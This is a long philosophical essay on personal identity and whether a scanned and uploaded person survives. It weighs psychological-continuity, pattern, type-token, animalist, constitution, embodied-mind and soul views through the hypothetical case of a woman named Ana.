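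Gäb (2023), in *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, argues that continuity of memory and character does not settle whether you will still be there after being uploaded. He imagines a device that replaces all your thoughts with his, so that you see the flower he sees and feel what he feels. There would still be two experiences, yours and his, each from its own point of view. He calls this bare point of view the "minimal self" and says it is what he cares about when he thinks about death. Nobody knows what keeps it in existence, so uploading would be "a shot in the dark", but he thinks a dying person should probably try it because they have nothing to lose.

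Gäb admits that he doesn't know how his minimal self continues from one day to the next either, but he says he knows that it does, because his experiences keep feeling like his. An example of Parfit's suggests that this feeling is poor evidence. In a version of the story where the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, he thinks "Snow is falling" just before pressing the button. The replica wakes on Mars, seems to remember having just had that thought, and adds, "So it must be cold." It would seem to the replica that one thinker had both thoughts, but the traveller had the first and the replica had the second. The survival of a minimal self would therefore feel the same as psychological continuity without one. Gäb's doubts about uploading then apply to a night's sleep as well, unless there is some further reason to treat the two differently, though the example does not prove that there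 is no minimal self.

### Replacing one per cent a month

Chalmers has an argument that may reassure people who worry about a break in their stream of consciousness. It returns to gradual replacement, which involves no break. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits every month for 100 months, and Chalmers takes it from his earlier argument that Dave remains conscious throughout. If Daveₙ is the person who exists after n months, the argument is:

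1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

Premise 2 only applies the transitivity of identity 100 times, so a critic will probably reject premise 1 and say that one of the operations kills Dave. But the surgeons could divide that operation into ever smaller ones, as in the argument about consciousness, until the critic had to say that losing one neuron can kill a person, although people lose neurons all the time.

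A more careful critic could say that no single operation kills Dave, just as removing one grain doesn't destroy a heap of sand, though removing every grain does. Perhaps Dave survives each month to a large degree and the whole procedure hardly at all, or there may be no definite answer in the middle. Chalmers finds it counterintuitive that survival could come in degrees. He also sees no reason to think that Dave is slowly dying, since our brains replace their matter over the years and nobody thinks this slowly kills us. Chalmers's comparison supports his view only up to a point, because a living brain replaces its own matter with more of the same kind, whereas Dave ends up with no living tissue in his head. Someone who thinks we are essentially living things could consider that difference decisive.

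Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave can survive it over eight years, it is hard to see why he could not survive it over several hours, awake the whole time. Replacing a few neurons would not interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next, so it would continue as a single stream from beginning to end, and the original person would still be there. Chalmers regards this continuity as an extremely strong basis for saying that someone has survived. The surgeons could go faster, taking minutes and then seconds, until they replaced the whole brain at once. Chalmers therefore adds a second argument, that since Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives instant uploading.

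The last increase in speed, from very fast to instant, is the hardest to justify. Every gradual procedure, however fast, has stages when new parts work alongside old ones, but the instant procedure has none. A property shared by every member of a series may not hold for its limit. The fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all greater than zero, but they approach zero. Chalmers acknowledges that the case for continuous consciousness becomes less secure at high speeds, because the surgeons would be replacing such large pieces. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages transmit identity from the old system to the new one. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one by one, even within a few days, plausibly still have the same ship, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. He is unsure how far the comparison extends to people, since the question about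 the ship may be partly a matter of words.

The reply is plausible because each new circuit joins a brain that is already thinking. After a month, 99 per cent of Dave's old brain is still working alongside the first circuit, and after two months that mixed brain takes in another. In Ana's case, no part of her brain ever worked together with any part of the computer, and she was not awake during the transfer. So even if Chalmers is right about Dave, his argument about an unbroken stream of consciousness does not apply to her.

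### Whether speed and distance can matter

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think it is a mistake to treat people like Dave and Ana differently. They address those who believe that gradual replacement would preserve a person but a destructive scan would produce someone else, even if both worked perfectly. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both procedures produce artificial brains identical down to the last atom. They then connect the two procedures through the case of instant replacement.

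They argue that scanning someone and building the artificial brain across the room differs from instant replacement only in distance. Gradual replacement involves distance too, because an artificial neuron cannot occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces and must sit perhaps 10 to 100 microns away. Over billions of neurons, these small jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Anyone who thinks distance matters must accept one of two awkward positions: either there is a precise distance at which the person dies and somebody new appears, or there is a range in which the artificial brain belongs partly to the old person and partly to a new one, in proportions that depend on where it stands.

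Instant replacement differs from slow replacement only in speed, and it raises the same difficulty. Even "slow" replacement would be fast. A machine would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second to finish in 100 days, and about a million every second to finish in one day. Wiley and Koene see no reason to think identity depends on the rate. No measurement of the finished brain could reveal such a dependence, so they prefer the simpler theory without it. They deny relying on the paradox of the heap, because everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the dispute here is about whether slow and instant replacement differ at all in their effect on identity.

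They seem to be right that distance is irrelevant in itself. The argument about speed is less convincing, because it relies heavily on the finished brains being the same. Identity over time depends on history, and two things can match atom for atom but have different histories. Suppose sailors have kept one ship afloat for fifty years and a shipyard finished an exact match last week. No measurement of the ships would reveal which was which, but only the first is the old ship. A defender of gradual replacement can make the same point about brains. She values the overlap between old and new parts, and speed matters only because replacing everything at once leaves no time for any overlap.

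Wiley and Koene could ask in reply how much overlap is enough. If 100 stages preserve Dave, presumably 50 do, and perhaps ten. With two stages, surgeons replace half the brain, let the halves work together for a moment, and replace the rest. It would be surprising if Dave's survival depended on that moment. A defender of the overlap requirement probably has to accept that some of these cases have no definite answer. Many people find this hard to believe about their own survival, though Parfit accepts it.

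Even if the two procedures are equivalent, that does not settle whether Ana survived. Wiley and Koene say their argument does not prove that scanning preserves anyone, and that someone could consistently conclude that gradual replacement also kills people. They give other reasons for thinking that people survive both, including a comparison with copies of a book. Ana's case also differs from theirs because a computer runs her as a program, whereas they simplify the comparison by having both procedures produce physically identical artificial brains. A functionalist may think this difference does not matter, but others will disagree.

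### A scanner built by an enemy

The teletransporter exists to get people to Mars, whereas a hostile AI might scan Ana for research, or to predict people like her, without caring whether she survives. It may seem odd that a machine could save someone's life when its builder didn't intend it to.

The builder's aims make no difference on the narrow version, because no scanner is a normal cause of memory, or on the widest version, because any cause is enough. They could matter only on the wide version, which requires a reliable cause, but a machine can be reliable whatever its purpose. A burglar's hidden camera can record a room as accurately as one installed by the owner. Parfit's definition of quasi-memory requires that the apparent memory depend on the past experience, and includes no condition about anyone's intentions. The upload's apparent memories depend very closely on Ana's experiences.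 If she had grown up in a different town, the scan would have been different and the upload would seem to remember that town.

The AI's aims affect what happens to the file after the scan. An AI that wanted only to study human brains might never run Ana's file, or might run a version altered to suit an experiment. But if an upload does exist, whether it is Ana seems to depend only on whether it matches her, not on how likely the AI was to run her file. Suppose the AI runs one file in a million, chosen at random, and the file is Ana's. Someone could object that scanning by this AI is not a reliable way to preserve anybody, and that even Ana has therefore not survived. This seems to confuse how reliably the AI runs files with how reliably an upload matches the person scanned. Parfit gives a similar reason for accepting any cause at all, which is that a patient cured by an unreliable treatment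 is just as healthy as if the treatment had been reliable.

But the match could also be a matter of luck. Suppose the AI's scanner usually garbles the memories it records, but Ana's file happens to come out perfect. On the wide version the upload might not be Ana, while on the widest version it would be, even though it would have the same memories either way and all of them would have come from her. It is hard to believe that her survival depends on how the scanner performed on other people. A supporter of the wide version could avoid this result by asking only whether the process worked properly in Ana's case, not how often it works. This test would still exclude memories written in from surveillance footage, because they would not come from the traces in Ana's brain. It would also allow a scanner built by an enemy to preserve her.

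## Survival as the persistence of a pattern

On every version of the psychological view, it matters whether the upload's memories came from Ana's. A simpler view is that Ana is a pattern, an organisation of information that her brain carried and a computer could carry instead. The upload might then be Ana just because it has the same organisation. The scan would matter only because there is no other practical way to get a match.

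The roboticist Hans Moravec named this view "Pattern Identity". In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) contrasts it with "Body Identity", which holds that a person lasts only as long as the body's material does. Pattern Identity holds that the essence of a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", and that the rest is "mere jelly". His example is the message "I am not jelly", which passes from his brain through a keyboard and wiring into printed books. He thinks it most useful to say that there is one message throughout, and that it survives until the last written copy is gone and people have forgotten it. He likewise thinks that a person is not dead until someone erases the last copy of them.

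In *Who am I + What am I*, the inventor Kurzweil (2023) says that most cells in the body last only a few weeks and that even neurons, which last longer, keep replacing their molecules, so only the pattern persists. He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past the rocks in a stream.

Even if he is right about the biology, it shows only that a person doesn't need any particular molecules, not that she could survive losing all of them at once, as Ana would have to. The stream analogy has the same limitation. A second stream built with identical rocks would contain a second ripple exactly like the first, but nobody would say that the first ripple had moved.

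Kurzweil notes that someone could copy him while he slept, and he might never find out. He concludes that the copy would not be him, even though it shared his pattern, and that destroying him afterwards would end his life. He thinks gradual replacement amounts to the same thing as copying him and destroying the original, because it also leaves a new body and no old one. But ordinary life is a kind of gradual replacement too, so he wonders whether other people who merely resemble him are constantly taking his place. He leaves the question open.

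### Types and tokens

Charles Peirce, a nineteenth-century philosopher, pointed out that a page may contain about twenty instances of "the", although English has only one such word. Philosophers call the word a type and each instance a token. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, applies the distinction to people. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives because other tokens of it exist. A person might likewise be a type, with a brain as one token and a running emulation as another.

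The pattern view can therefore mean two things. A person might be the type itself, which is present wherever anything has the right organisation. Or it might be a concrete thing that lasts as long as something continues its pattern, like a wave crossing a lake through constantly changing water. An exactly similar wave on another lake would be a different wave. Moravec's writing fits both readings. His message is a type, but when he imagines a machine that takes him apart and rebuilds him elsewhere, he says that his pattern "moves continuously" through the transmitting beam.

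If Ana is a type, she still exists before anyone runs her file, as a novel exists while every copy is closed, but if she is a concrete thing, the file probably only makes it possible to bring her back. Moravec asks whether a person who is a type needs hardware at all. He suggests that all the person's future experiences may already be implicit in the pattern, and that "mere mathematical existence" would feel the same to them as being simulated, but he doesn't pursue the idea. If this were true, an AI could not end Ana's existence even by deleting the archive, and there would be little point in asking whether she had survived.

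Walker thinks types and tokens both matter. He accepts a bodily view of tokens and a psychological view of types, so on his account the AI destroyed the token of Ana but the type continues. He supports this with a story in which you learn that a stroke will permanently damage your memory and intelligence within twelve hours. Aliens can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may survive. Most people Walker has asked would choose the replica. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish and that you would rather live with the damage than die, and he infers that people choose the replica because they expect to survive as the replica.

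The inference is open to doubt because people may find it hard to obey the stipulation. Someone who values her own intelligence may want it to continue, and may mistake this for a wish to continue herself. Ana also fares worse than the stroke patient on Walker's account. The patient gives up her token to save abilities she is about to lose, whereas Ana was healthy and gained nothing by losing hers.

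In another of Walker's stories, humanity discovers that alien machines have been vaporising everyone's body each night and replacing it with an exact duplicate, to protect people from radiation. He thinks most of us would conclude that we had existed for years, not just since this morning. That seems right, and fear of an unfamiliar machine can't distort the answer, because the replacements have already happened. But the machines copy each body from the previous one, so the story supports the wide psychological view as well as it supports the pattern view.

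### Goldwater's argument from fax machines

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading can preserve people only if minds are abstract objects. As a child he was puzzled that his father's fax machine could send a sheet of paper down a telephone line, and that the sheet was still there afterwards. In fact the machine sends instructions for printing a second sheet. The argument runs roughly as follows:

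1. Uploading, like faxing, transmits only information.
2. Nobody can send a material object by transmitting information.
3. Therefore, uploading can transmit a mind only if the mind is itself information, which is abstract.

Goldwater illustrates this with novels and paintings. A novel survives in a digital library even if every earlier copy burns, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the scan. He says this is because a novel is abstract and can have any number of equally genuine copies, whereas a painting is a single concrete thing. If Ana is like a painting, the archive contains only a very detailed picture of her.

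Goldwater thinks that most theories of personal identity treat minds as concrete, though he does not himself claim that minds are abstract. He includes Locke's theory, which might seem to allow survival through uploading. In Locke's example, a prince wakes up in a cobbler's body because a soul has carried his memories there. Goldwater compares the soul's transfer of memories to posting a letter, and uploading to faxing one.

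Chalmers also seems to treat people as concrete things, yet he argues that they could survive uploading. His argument moves from the gradual replacement of Dave's brain to instant uploading. Goldwater replies that gradual replacement isn't uploading at all. If someone replaced a sheet of paper bit by bit, we could call it "gradual faxing", but nobody would receive a fax. So even if Dave survives having his parts replaced, that gives us no reason to think he would survive being transmitted. The same distinction weakens an argument in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation*, which treats cochlear and retinal implants as evidence that people are patterns. The implants show only that someone can survive with an artificial part.

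Goldwater's reply works well if surgeons fit silicon parts inside Dave's skull. It works less well for an operation that Moravec (1989) describes in *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon measures the top layer of a patient's brain, models it in a computer beside the operating table, connects the model to the remaining tissue and removes the original layer. It repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty, and the patient stays conscious throughout. This operation both replaces parts of the brain and sends information to a machine outside the body, so the two processes are not as unrelated as Goldwater suggests. This does little to help Ana's case, because her brain and the computer never worked together.

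Someone who thinks Ana is a concrete thing that can pass from brain to computer will reject premise 2. Goldwater answers that the original sheet normally remains after a fax, so a concrete thing that travelled this way would be in two places at once, which only abstract objects can be. Nothing was in two places in Ana's case, because the scan killed her. But the scanner could have recorded the same information without harming her, and it is hard to see why killing her should help her travel.

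### Whether a person could be a type

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson finds it impossible to take seriously the suggestion that people literally are patterns. A human body has countless patterns, including the position of its limbs and the flow of material through its gut, and he has no idea what could make exactly one of them conscious. He also argues that patterns don't change. When we rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change, but the square pattern doesn't become circular. Olson is sometimes awake and sometimes asleep, so he does change and therefore cannot be a pattern. He could be an instance of one, but so is every concrete object, and this doesn't explain how he could get into a computer.

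Goldwater offers some replies for the view, though he does not consider them decisive. An author can revise a novel, and not just one copy of it, so perhaps some abstract objects do change. It may be no harder to say which pattern a person is than to say exactly which atoms make up a body. We might also say that a type does things because its tokens do, just as someone who believes he is a soul can still say he runs fast, although only his body runs.

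This last reply is less convincing for pain than for running. Suppose the upload is in pain. If the type called Ana feels pain only in the sense that one of its tokens does, then the token is what suffers. When Ana worried about future pain, she was presumably worried about whatever would feel it. So her concern seems to have been about tokens, even if "Ana" names a type.

Parfit discusses the same issue in a section of *Reasons and Persons* called "Am I a Token or a Type?" Goldwater cites him for the objection that it would be inappropriate to love a type, which could not love anyone back. Goldwater answers that people do love symphonies and books, not just particular performances and copies, and that if one person is a type then so is everyone, so both lovers would be types. Walker takes Parfit to argue that only the type matters, and disagrees because he thinks the token matters too. The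 two readings are compatible, because someone could deny that people are types and still think that nothing important is lost when one token replaces another.

### The twin objection

Chalmers's remark about his molecule-for-molecule twin can be used against the pattern view. If the AI shoots Ana and spares an exact duplicate in the next room, Ana does not seem to survive as the duplicate. If so, having the same organisation is not enough for survival, and it is unclear why it would be enough when the duplicate is a program that starts running after her death.

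Hauskeller defends a similar point by imagining two people so absorbed in the same novel, at the same pace, that their minds have the same contents. They would still be two selves. A pattern theorist can answer that these readers do not share a pattern, because their memories and characters differ even while their current thoughts match. Olson's example avoids this problem. In it, two societies have copies of a scan of Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself the ordeal, while the Austrian society wants to bring back the man. Olson points out that the two societies could do nothing differently to get these different results, although a person and a replica are surely not the same thing.

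Someone who thinks people are types can accept this result and say that the British society would be interrogating Wittgenstein. Olson concedes that this solves the problem but rejects the view for other reasons. Walker's version also explains why the duplicate next door is little comfort to Ana, because she is about to lose her token.

Moravec adds that copies soon diverge. If someone makes two copies of a person and destroys one immediately, he thinks everything the person might have done is still possible. If both copies live for a year first, he thinks destroying one is the murder of a unique human being. He regards the terror that someone with a fresh backup would still feel as an "evolutionary hangover", like a fear of flying. But fear of flying is irrational because crashes are rare, whereas Ana is certain to be shot. Her duplicate will not feel the bullet, and she will have none of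 its later experiences.

Parfit's treatment of clubs suggests a more modest reply. If two clubs with the same rules exist side by side, it matters which one somebody has joined. But if a club stops meeting and some of its members start one with the same name and rules years later, we may know everything that happened and still find no answer to whether it is the old club or a new one exactly like it. Parfit thinks the same can be true of people, provided there is no soul or other further fact. While Ana and her duplicate are both alive, they are two people, and it matters which of them is in pain. Once she is dead and the upload is running, "Ana" and "someone exactly like Ana" may be two descriptions of the same outcome. We therefore can't infer that the upload is not Ana from the fact that a living duplicate is not, but this does not establish that the upload is Ana.

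### A file produced by chance

Suppose the AI never scanned Ana and knows nothing about her. It generates brain files at random, and by an extremely unlikely coincidence one is identical to the file a scan of her would have produced. When someone runs the file, the upload seems to remember Ana's childhood and believes it is Ana.

If Ana is a type, the upload is Ana, even though the file did not come from a scan. If she is a concrete thing whose pattern must be carried on, the upload is someone else, because nothing carried the pattern from her brain to the file. A pattern theorist could drop that requirement and say that a concrete person continues wherever the same pattern reappears. The upload would then be Ana, but the comparison with a wave would no longer apply.

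The upload is not Ana on any of the three versions of the psychological view. Even the widest version, which allows any kind of cause, requires a causal connection between Ana's experiences and the upload's memories. This file would have been the same if she had never been born, so it lacks that connection.

Someone who thinks that people are types could accept that the upload is Ana, just as we could read and perform a monkey's chance typing of *Hamlet* as *Hamlet*. But on this view, if the AI ran the file while Ana was alive on another continent, part of her life would be going on in a computer that had no connection with her. An AI that generated every possible brain file would also have brought back everyone who ever died, along with far more people who never lived.

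A type theorist could avoid these results by making origin part of what defines a type. Hauskeller mentions stories by Jorge Luis Borges and Arthur Danto in which two indistinguishable objects are different works because they are about different things. Similarly, the chance file might describe a merely possible woman, while a file made from Ana's brain describes Ana. The pattern view would then require a causal chain after all, and would give the same answer as the widest psychological view in both cases.

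## Views that tie a person to an organism, a brain or a soul

A scanner stored Ana's memories in a file, and a simulation restored them two centuries later. Whether Ana survived depends on what sort of thing she was. If she was a living organism, or the part of a brain that makes someone conscious, then the scanner made a record of her and destroyed her. If she had a soul, we may learn nothing from the record about where she went.

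### The thinking-animal argument

Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, means that the person and the organism are numerically identical. On this view, Ana is the organism that began as an embryo and later learned to talk, not something that owns it or lives inside it. Olson estimates that about nine in ten philosophers writing on personal identity deny animalism or say things that conflict with it, though it may sound like a truism.

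The view leaves open whether other kinds of thing can be people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) explains that most animalists think "person" names a phase, as "teenager" does. A human animal enters the phase when it becomes rational and self-conscious, usually at about age two, and may leave it without ceasing to exist. Gods, aliens and machines could be people too. An animalist can therefore agree that Ana's upload is a conscious person but deny that it is Ana.

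Suppose Ana is sitting in a chair, some years before the robots arrive, thinking about lunch. Olson's argument, applied to her, is:

1. There is a human animal in Ana's chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. Ana is the one and only thinking being in the chair.
4. Therefore, Ana is that animal.

The argument is valid, so anyone who denies the conclusion must reject a premise. Rejecting premise 1 means denying that human animals exist, and apparently that any other organisms do. A few metaphysicians have done this, but most opponents of animalism prefer not to.

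Anyone who rejects premise 2 has to explain why an animal with a healthy human brain and a long education cannot think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sydney Shoemaker's explanation. Mental states have characteristic effects, as when pain makes us cry out, and Shoemaker holds that these effects must occur in the same being that had the state. If surgeons moved Ana's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, into another head, her plans would take effect there, so the being that made the plans must have moved too. No organism would have moved, so on this view no organism makes plans. The same reasoning applies to every animal and has the odd implication that dogs, strictly speaking, do not feel pain.

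Anyone who rejects premise 3 must accept that two beings are thinking about lunch. The animal believes, for the same reasons as Ana, that it is not an animal, and it is wrong. Olson points out that Ana could never know that she was not the one making this mistake. Harold Noonan replies that "I" always refers to the person, even when the animal thinks it, so the animal's belief is about Ana and is true. His reply removes the mistake, but there are still two thinkers.

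The same argument can be made about Ana's head. There is a head in the chair, it is thinking, and Ana is the only thinking being there, so Ana is a head. The argument also works for her brain, or for everything from the waist up. These conclusions can't all be true, so animalists need a reason to prefer the whole organism. Some adopt Peter van Inwagen's view that living organisms are the only things with parts, so that strictly there are no heads. Olson admits that this will appeal only to people who already accept van Inwagen's view. Without a reason to prefer the organism, the argument shows only that Ana is something material that thinks, which describes a brain about as well as an animal.

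### Why nobody can upload an organism

In his essay on transhumanism, Olson argues that organisms cannot be uploaded because a material thing can replace all of its matter over time, as living bodies do, but not all at once. It therefore cannot travel as information. Goldwater's argument about fax machines has a similar premise, but Olson suggests a reason for it: a persisting thing must help to cause its own continued existence. Food and medicine may contribute, but they cannot be the only causes. After the scan, Ana's organism contributed nothing further to the process, which the scanner, the archive and the computer completed.

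The scanner may leave an organism unharmed, kill it or scatter its atoms, but it never moves the organism into the computer, and the computer was never an embryo. On this view, Ana died, and the upload is a new person who begins to exist when someone runs the file, with vivid apparent memories of Ana's life. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) argues that if we are animals, neither uploading nor an afterlife would let us outlive the animal.

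Animalists disagree about when Ana ceased to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some, including Olson, think an organism lasts only as long as life processes such as breathing and metabolism continue. On this view Ana ceased to exist when she died, and she did not become a corpse. Others, including David Mackie, think an organism lasts as long as its parts keep enough of the structure that made it fit for life. On their view Ana may have lain dead beside the scanner for some time before she ceased to exist.

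A small change to the case makes animalism harder to accept. Suppose the scanner destroys only Ana's cerebrum and spares the lower brain, which controls breathing. With care, her body lives for another thirty years. An animalist has to say that Ana is alive throughout, though she will never be conscious again, and that if someone runs the file during those years, the being that asks after her family is somebody else. Olson can reply that families usually regard a real patient in a persistent vegetative state as still their relative, even if they think the patient's life has lost its value.

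Olson also raises a problem about two thinkers for people who expect to move into a computer. Suppose the right program can make a computer conscious. The computer existed before anyone ran the program, and it was not Ana. If running her file both made the computer conscious and brought Ana into it, the machine would contain two conscious beings. Both would seem to remember her childhood, and neither could know which of the two it was. Olson considers this absurd and concludes that believers in uploading must deny that a computer itself could ever be conscious and say that, at most, a person could inhabit one. Many believers would readily accept this, since they do not think of an upload as a metal box, but they then have to explain what it means to inhabit a computer.

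Olson thinks the best hope for those who believe we can survive uploading is a theory on which things extend through time as well as space. On this theory, Ana's adolescence is a part of her, as her nose is, and any parts of anything, from any times, make up a further object. One such object consists of Ana up to the scan and the upload from its first moment onwards. It is material, and it gets from the brain to the computer without any continuity of matter. But the theory also implies that there is an object consisting of Ana until midnight and a stranger from then on, and if Ana were about to be shot, that object's future would be no comfort to her. We still have to decide which of these objects are people. Olson doubts that those that move from a brain to a computer are, though he is not very confident about what ought to matter to us in such cases.

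### Brain transplants and remnant persons

In the usual objection to animalism, surgeons destroy Ben's brain and put Ana's in his head. The person who wakes up remembers Ana's childhood and asks for her family. Olson (2016), in *The Remnant-Person Problem*, concedes that people have an almost irresistible urge to say that Ana now has a new body. An animalist must say that Ben has a new brain and false beliefs about who he is, and that Ana is the body left without a brain. The objector concludes that if Ana could leave her animal behind, she was never that animal, since nothing can be separated from itself.

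Olson replies that the objection assumes that anyone psychologically continuous with Ana must be Ana, a principle most of his opponents reject. If the surgeons put each half of her brain into a different head, two people would be psychologically continuous with her, and they could not both be her. In real life, he adds, anyone psychologically continuous with you is you, so we naturally make the mistake of treating this continuity as conclusive.

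Mark Johnston raised a further difficulty for animalism. Halfway through the operation, machines are keeping Ana's brain alive outside her head. If it is still conscious and thinking her thoughts, there seems to be a person on the bench, whom Johnston calls a remnant person. The animalist says that Ana is the body on the table, so the remnant person must be someone else. If that person existed before the operation, two people were sharing Ana's body. If not, the surgeons created a person merely by cutting away tissue that had been keeping her brain alive. Olson adds that the rest of the operation is just as puzzling. Once the brain is in Ben's head, an animalist thinks only Ben is there, so the remnant person must have ceased to exist on being given a body, which would be strange.

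Olson agrees that this would be a mystery and admits that it has no really satisfying solution, though he argues that the problem is equally serious for animalism's main rival. One possible answer is that the remnant person is Ana, because the animal shrinks to a brain and later acquires a new body. *Animalism and Brains* gives this idea some support with a series of cases. A machine takes over the blood supply to someone's head while he watches, and then a cut through the neck severs his spinal cord. He seems to survive each step, and the paper argues that we could lose the rest of the body and still exist. Olson doubts that the animal would go with the brain, because no animal goes with its transplanted liver and because the body left behind may still be alive. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, mentions animalists who think the brain is different because it sustains the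 capacities characteristic of our kind.

These cases matter less for Ana than they may appear to, because in all of them the surgeons move living tissue. Someone may be convinced that Ana would wake up in Ben's body and still think that no part of her reached the computer.

### People constituted by animals

Lynne Rudder Baker keeps the close tie between Ana and the animal but denies that they are identical. She compares them to a statue and its marble. When a sculptor carves an ogre out of marble, the marble comes to constitute the statue. They share a location and all their matter, but they are two things, because the marble existed first. Baker thinks an animal comes to constitute a person in the same way when it develops a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself.

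The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this answers the thinking-animal argument. The marble is three metres tall in its own right, and the statue is that tall only because the marble is. The statue, however, is ugly in its own right, and the marble is ugly only because it constitutes the statue. Similarly, Ana has her self-conscious thoughts in her own right, while the animal has them only because it constitutes her. "The thinking being in the chair" is therefore ambiguous, and Baker can reject premise 3 without believing in two independent thinkers.

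On Baker's view, a person lasts as long as her first-person perspective does, and different things can constitute her at different times. Baker also accepts that there could be conscious, intelligent machines. Olson notes that together these claims would allow a computer to constitute someone who was once flesh and blood. Ana might then have survived as the upload, constituted by a computer instead of an organism.

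This does not show that Ana survived. The upload may have her first-person perspective or a new one exactly like it, and we cannot tell which from the comparison with statues. If it is a new one, Ana ceased to exist when the scanner ended her capacity for first-person thought. Olson objects that defenders of the constitution view assert that a person can survive without material continuity but never explain how. The comparison with statues also offers little support for survival. A statue can survive the replacement of an arm, but if someone ground it to dust and carved another from its measurements, most people would call the result a replica.

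### Embodied minds and continuous physical realisation

Abigail and Brittany Hensel are twins who share a body below the neck. Campbell and McMahan (2016), in *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, use them as a counterexample to animalism. Each twin has her own thoughts and character, feels sensations only on her own side and controls only the limbs on that side. They have two hearts and two stomachs, but a single liver and a single reproductive system, and all their organs work together as a unit. Campbell and McMahan conclude that there are two people here and one organism. The twins cannot both be the organism, and neither has the better claim, so neither is. If they are not organisms, presumably nobody else is either. Animalists cannot dismiss the example as science fiction, but they can answer that the twins are two overlapping organisms or a borderline case.

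On Jeff McMahan's embodied mind account, a person is part of an organism. Campbell and McMahan develop a version that assumes, for simplicity, that the mind is the brain. In this version, Ana is her functional brain, the regions that together give her the capacity for consciousness. Her organism is conscious only because it contains her, just as a car honks only because it has a horn. Ana would therefore go with her brain in a transplant.

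The account requires far less continuity of memory and character than Parfit's. If a disease wiped out everything Ana remembered but left her capable of consciousness, it seems that she would still exist. But a perfect record of her memories would not keep her in existence. The functional brain ceases to exist when it loses the capacity for consciousness, even if the dead organ is still in the skull, so Ana ceased to exist during the scan, once too little of her brain was working for her to be conscious again. She would still have ceased to exist if the scanner had left her lower brain intact and her body had gone on breathing. The upload is a different being, and if it is conscious, its mind belongs to the computer that runs it.

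Peter Unger reaches the same verdict about Ana for a slightly different reason in his book *Identity, Consciousness, and Value* (1990). He separates a person's core psychology, the basic capacities for experience and simple reasoning that nearly everyone has, from the memories and traits that make her distinctive. For her to survive, only the core has to last, but something physical must realise it continuously. Unger imagines a machine that records someone's full structure on tape, destroys her, and later builds an exactly similar person from the record. He denies that the original person survives, because the tape describes her capacity to reason and feel but does not realise it.

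Ana's file is a tape of this kind. Whoever runs it has to supply a machine to do the thinking. That makes it different from a sleeping brain, to which a defender of uploading might compare it, because a sleeper already has everything she needs to think. On Unger's view, Ana therefore ceased to exist when the scan destroyed the physical basis of her core capacities, and the upload is a new person with her distinctive psychology.

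This explains why Unger's theory and Parfit's wide criterion disagree about Ana, but it does not show which is right. Unger relies partly on a test of self-interest, in which we ask whether someone would choose some pain now to spare a future person much worse pain. People who expect to wake up as the rebuilt person will accept the pain, and people who expect to die will not, so the test may only reveal what they already believed.

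### Whether gradual replacement would help

Wiley and Koene think the speed of replacement cannot affect identity. Weber replies that speed does affect the identity of ordinary objects such as ships and cars, because it affects how far an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. In Weber's view, a new part can contribute to this process once it has worked alongside the old parts long enough to become established.

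Weber illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, where each new part takes three units of time to become integrated. If someone replaces one part per unit, then after ten units 97 parts are either original or integrated and three are still new. At five parts per unit the figure is 85, and at ten it is 70. By the same arithmetic, at 50 parts per unit no part would be original or integrated after two units, so the figure would be zero. This improves on simply requiring old and new parts to overlap, because it explains what the overlap is for and why replacing a brain in two quick halves might not be enough. Borderline cases remain, but Weber points out that we already have to accept them for cars and trees.

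If Weber is right, a brain could slowly turn into silicon while remaining one piece of hardware, and a person whose existence depended on that hardware could survive the change. Unger's requirement seems to allow this, since it concerns physical realisation and does not mention living tissue. A defender of McMahan's account would have to decide whether silicon can be part of a functional brain.

On Olson's version of animalism, nothing inorganic can become part of an animal, so a woman with an artificial leg is a slightly smaller animal with something attached to her. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced Ana's brain with silicon while her body stayed alive. Weber notes that the standard biological view implies she could survive this, because the organism would. But it is not clear that Ana would be doing the thinking, since the parts responsible for it would not be parts of her. If the surgeons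 later kept the silicon and cremated the body, Ana would be dead on this view, regardless of the silicon's output.

None of this helps Ana herself. Her brain and the computer never worked together, which is the equivalent of zero in Weber's example.

### Souls and further facts

Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher and transhumanist quoted in The New Atlantis, criticizes hopes of uploading for treating the mind as "the functional equivalent of a soul". But some philosophers believe that people do have souls, which raises the question of whether a soul would help Ana survive.

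According to further-fact views, we could know all the physical and psychological facts about Ana and the upload without knowing whether they are the same person. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher of religion, is perhaps the best-known recent defender of such a view. One of his arguments starts from the operation that puts each half of a brain into a different body. Suppose Ana learns that one of the two resulting people will be tortured and the other will receive a fortune. She could know everything about the surgery and both people's memories and still wonder which would happen to her. Her question seems to have a real answer. If it does, the answer must depend on something beyond what she knows.

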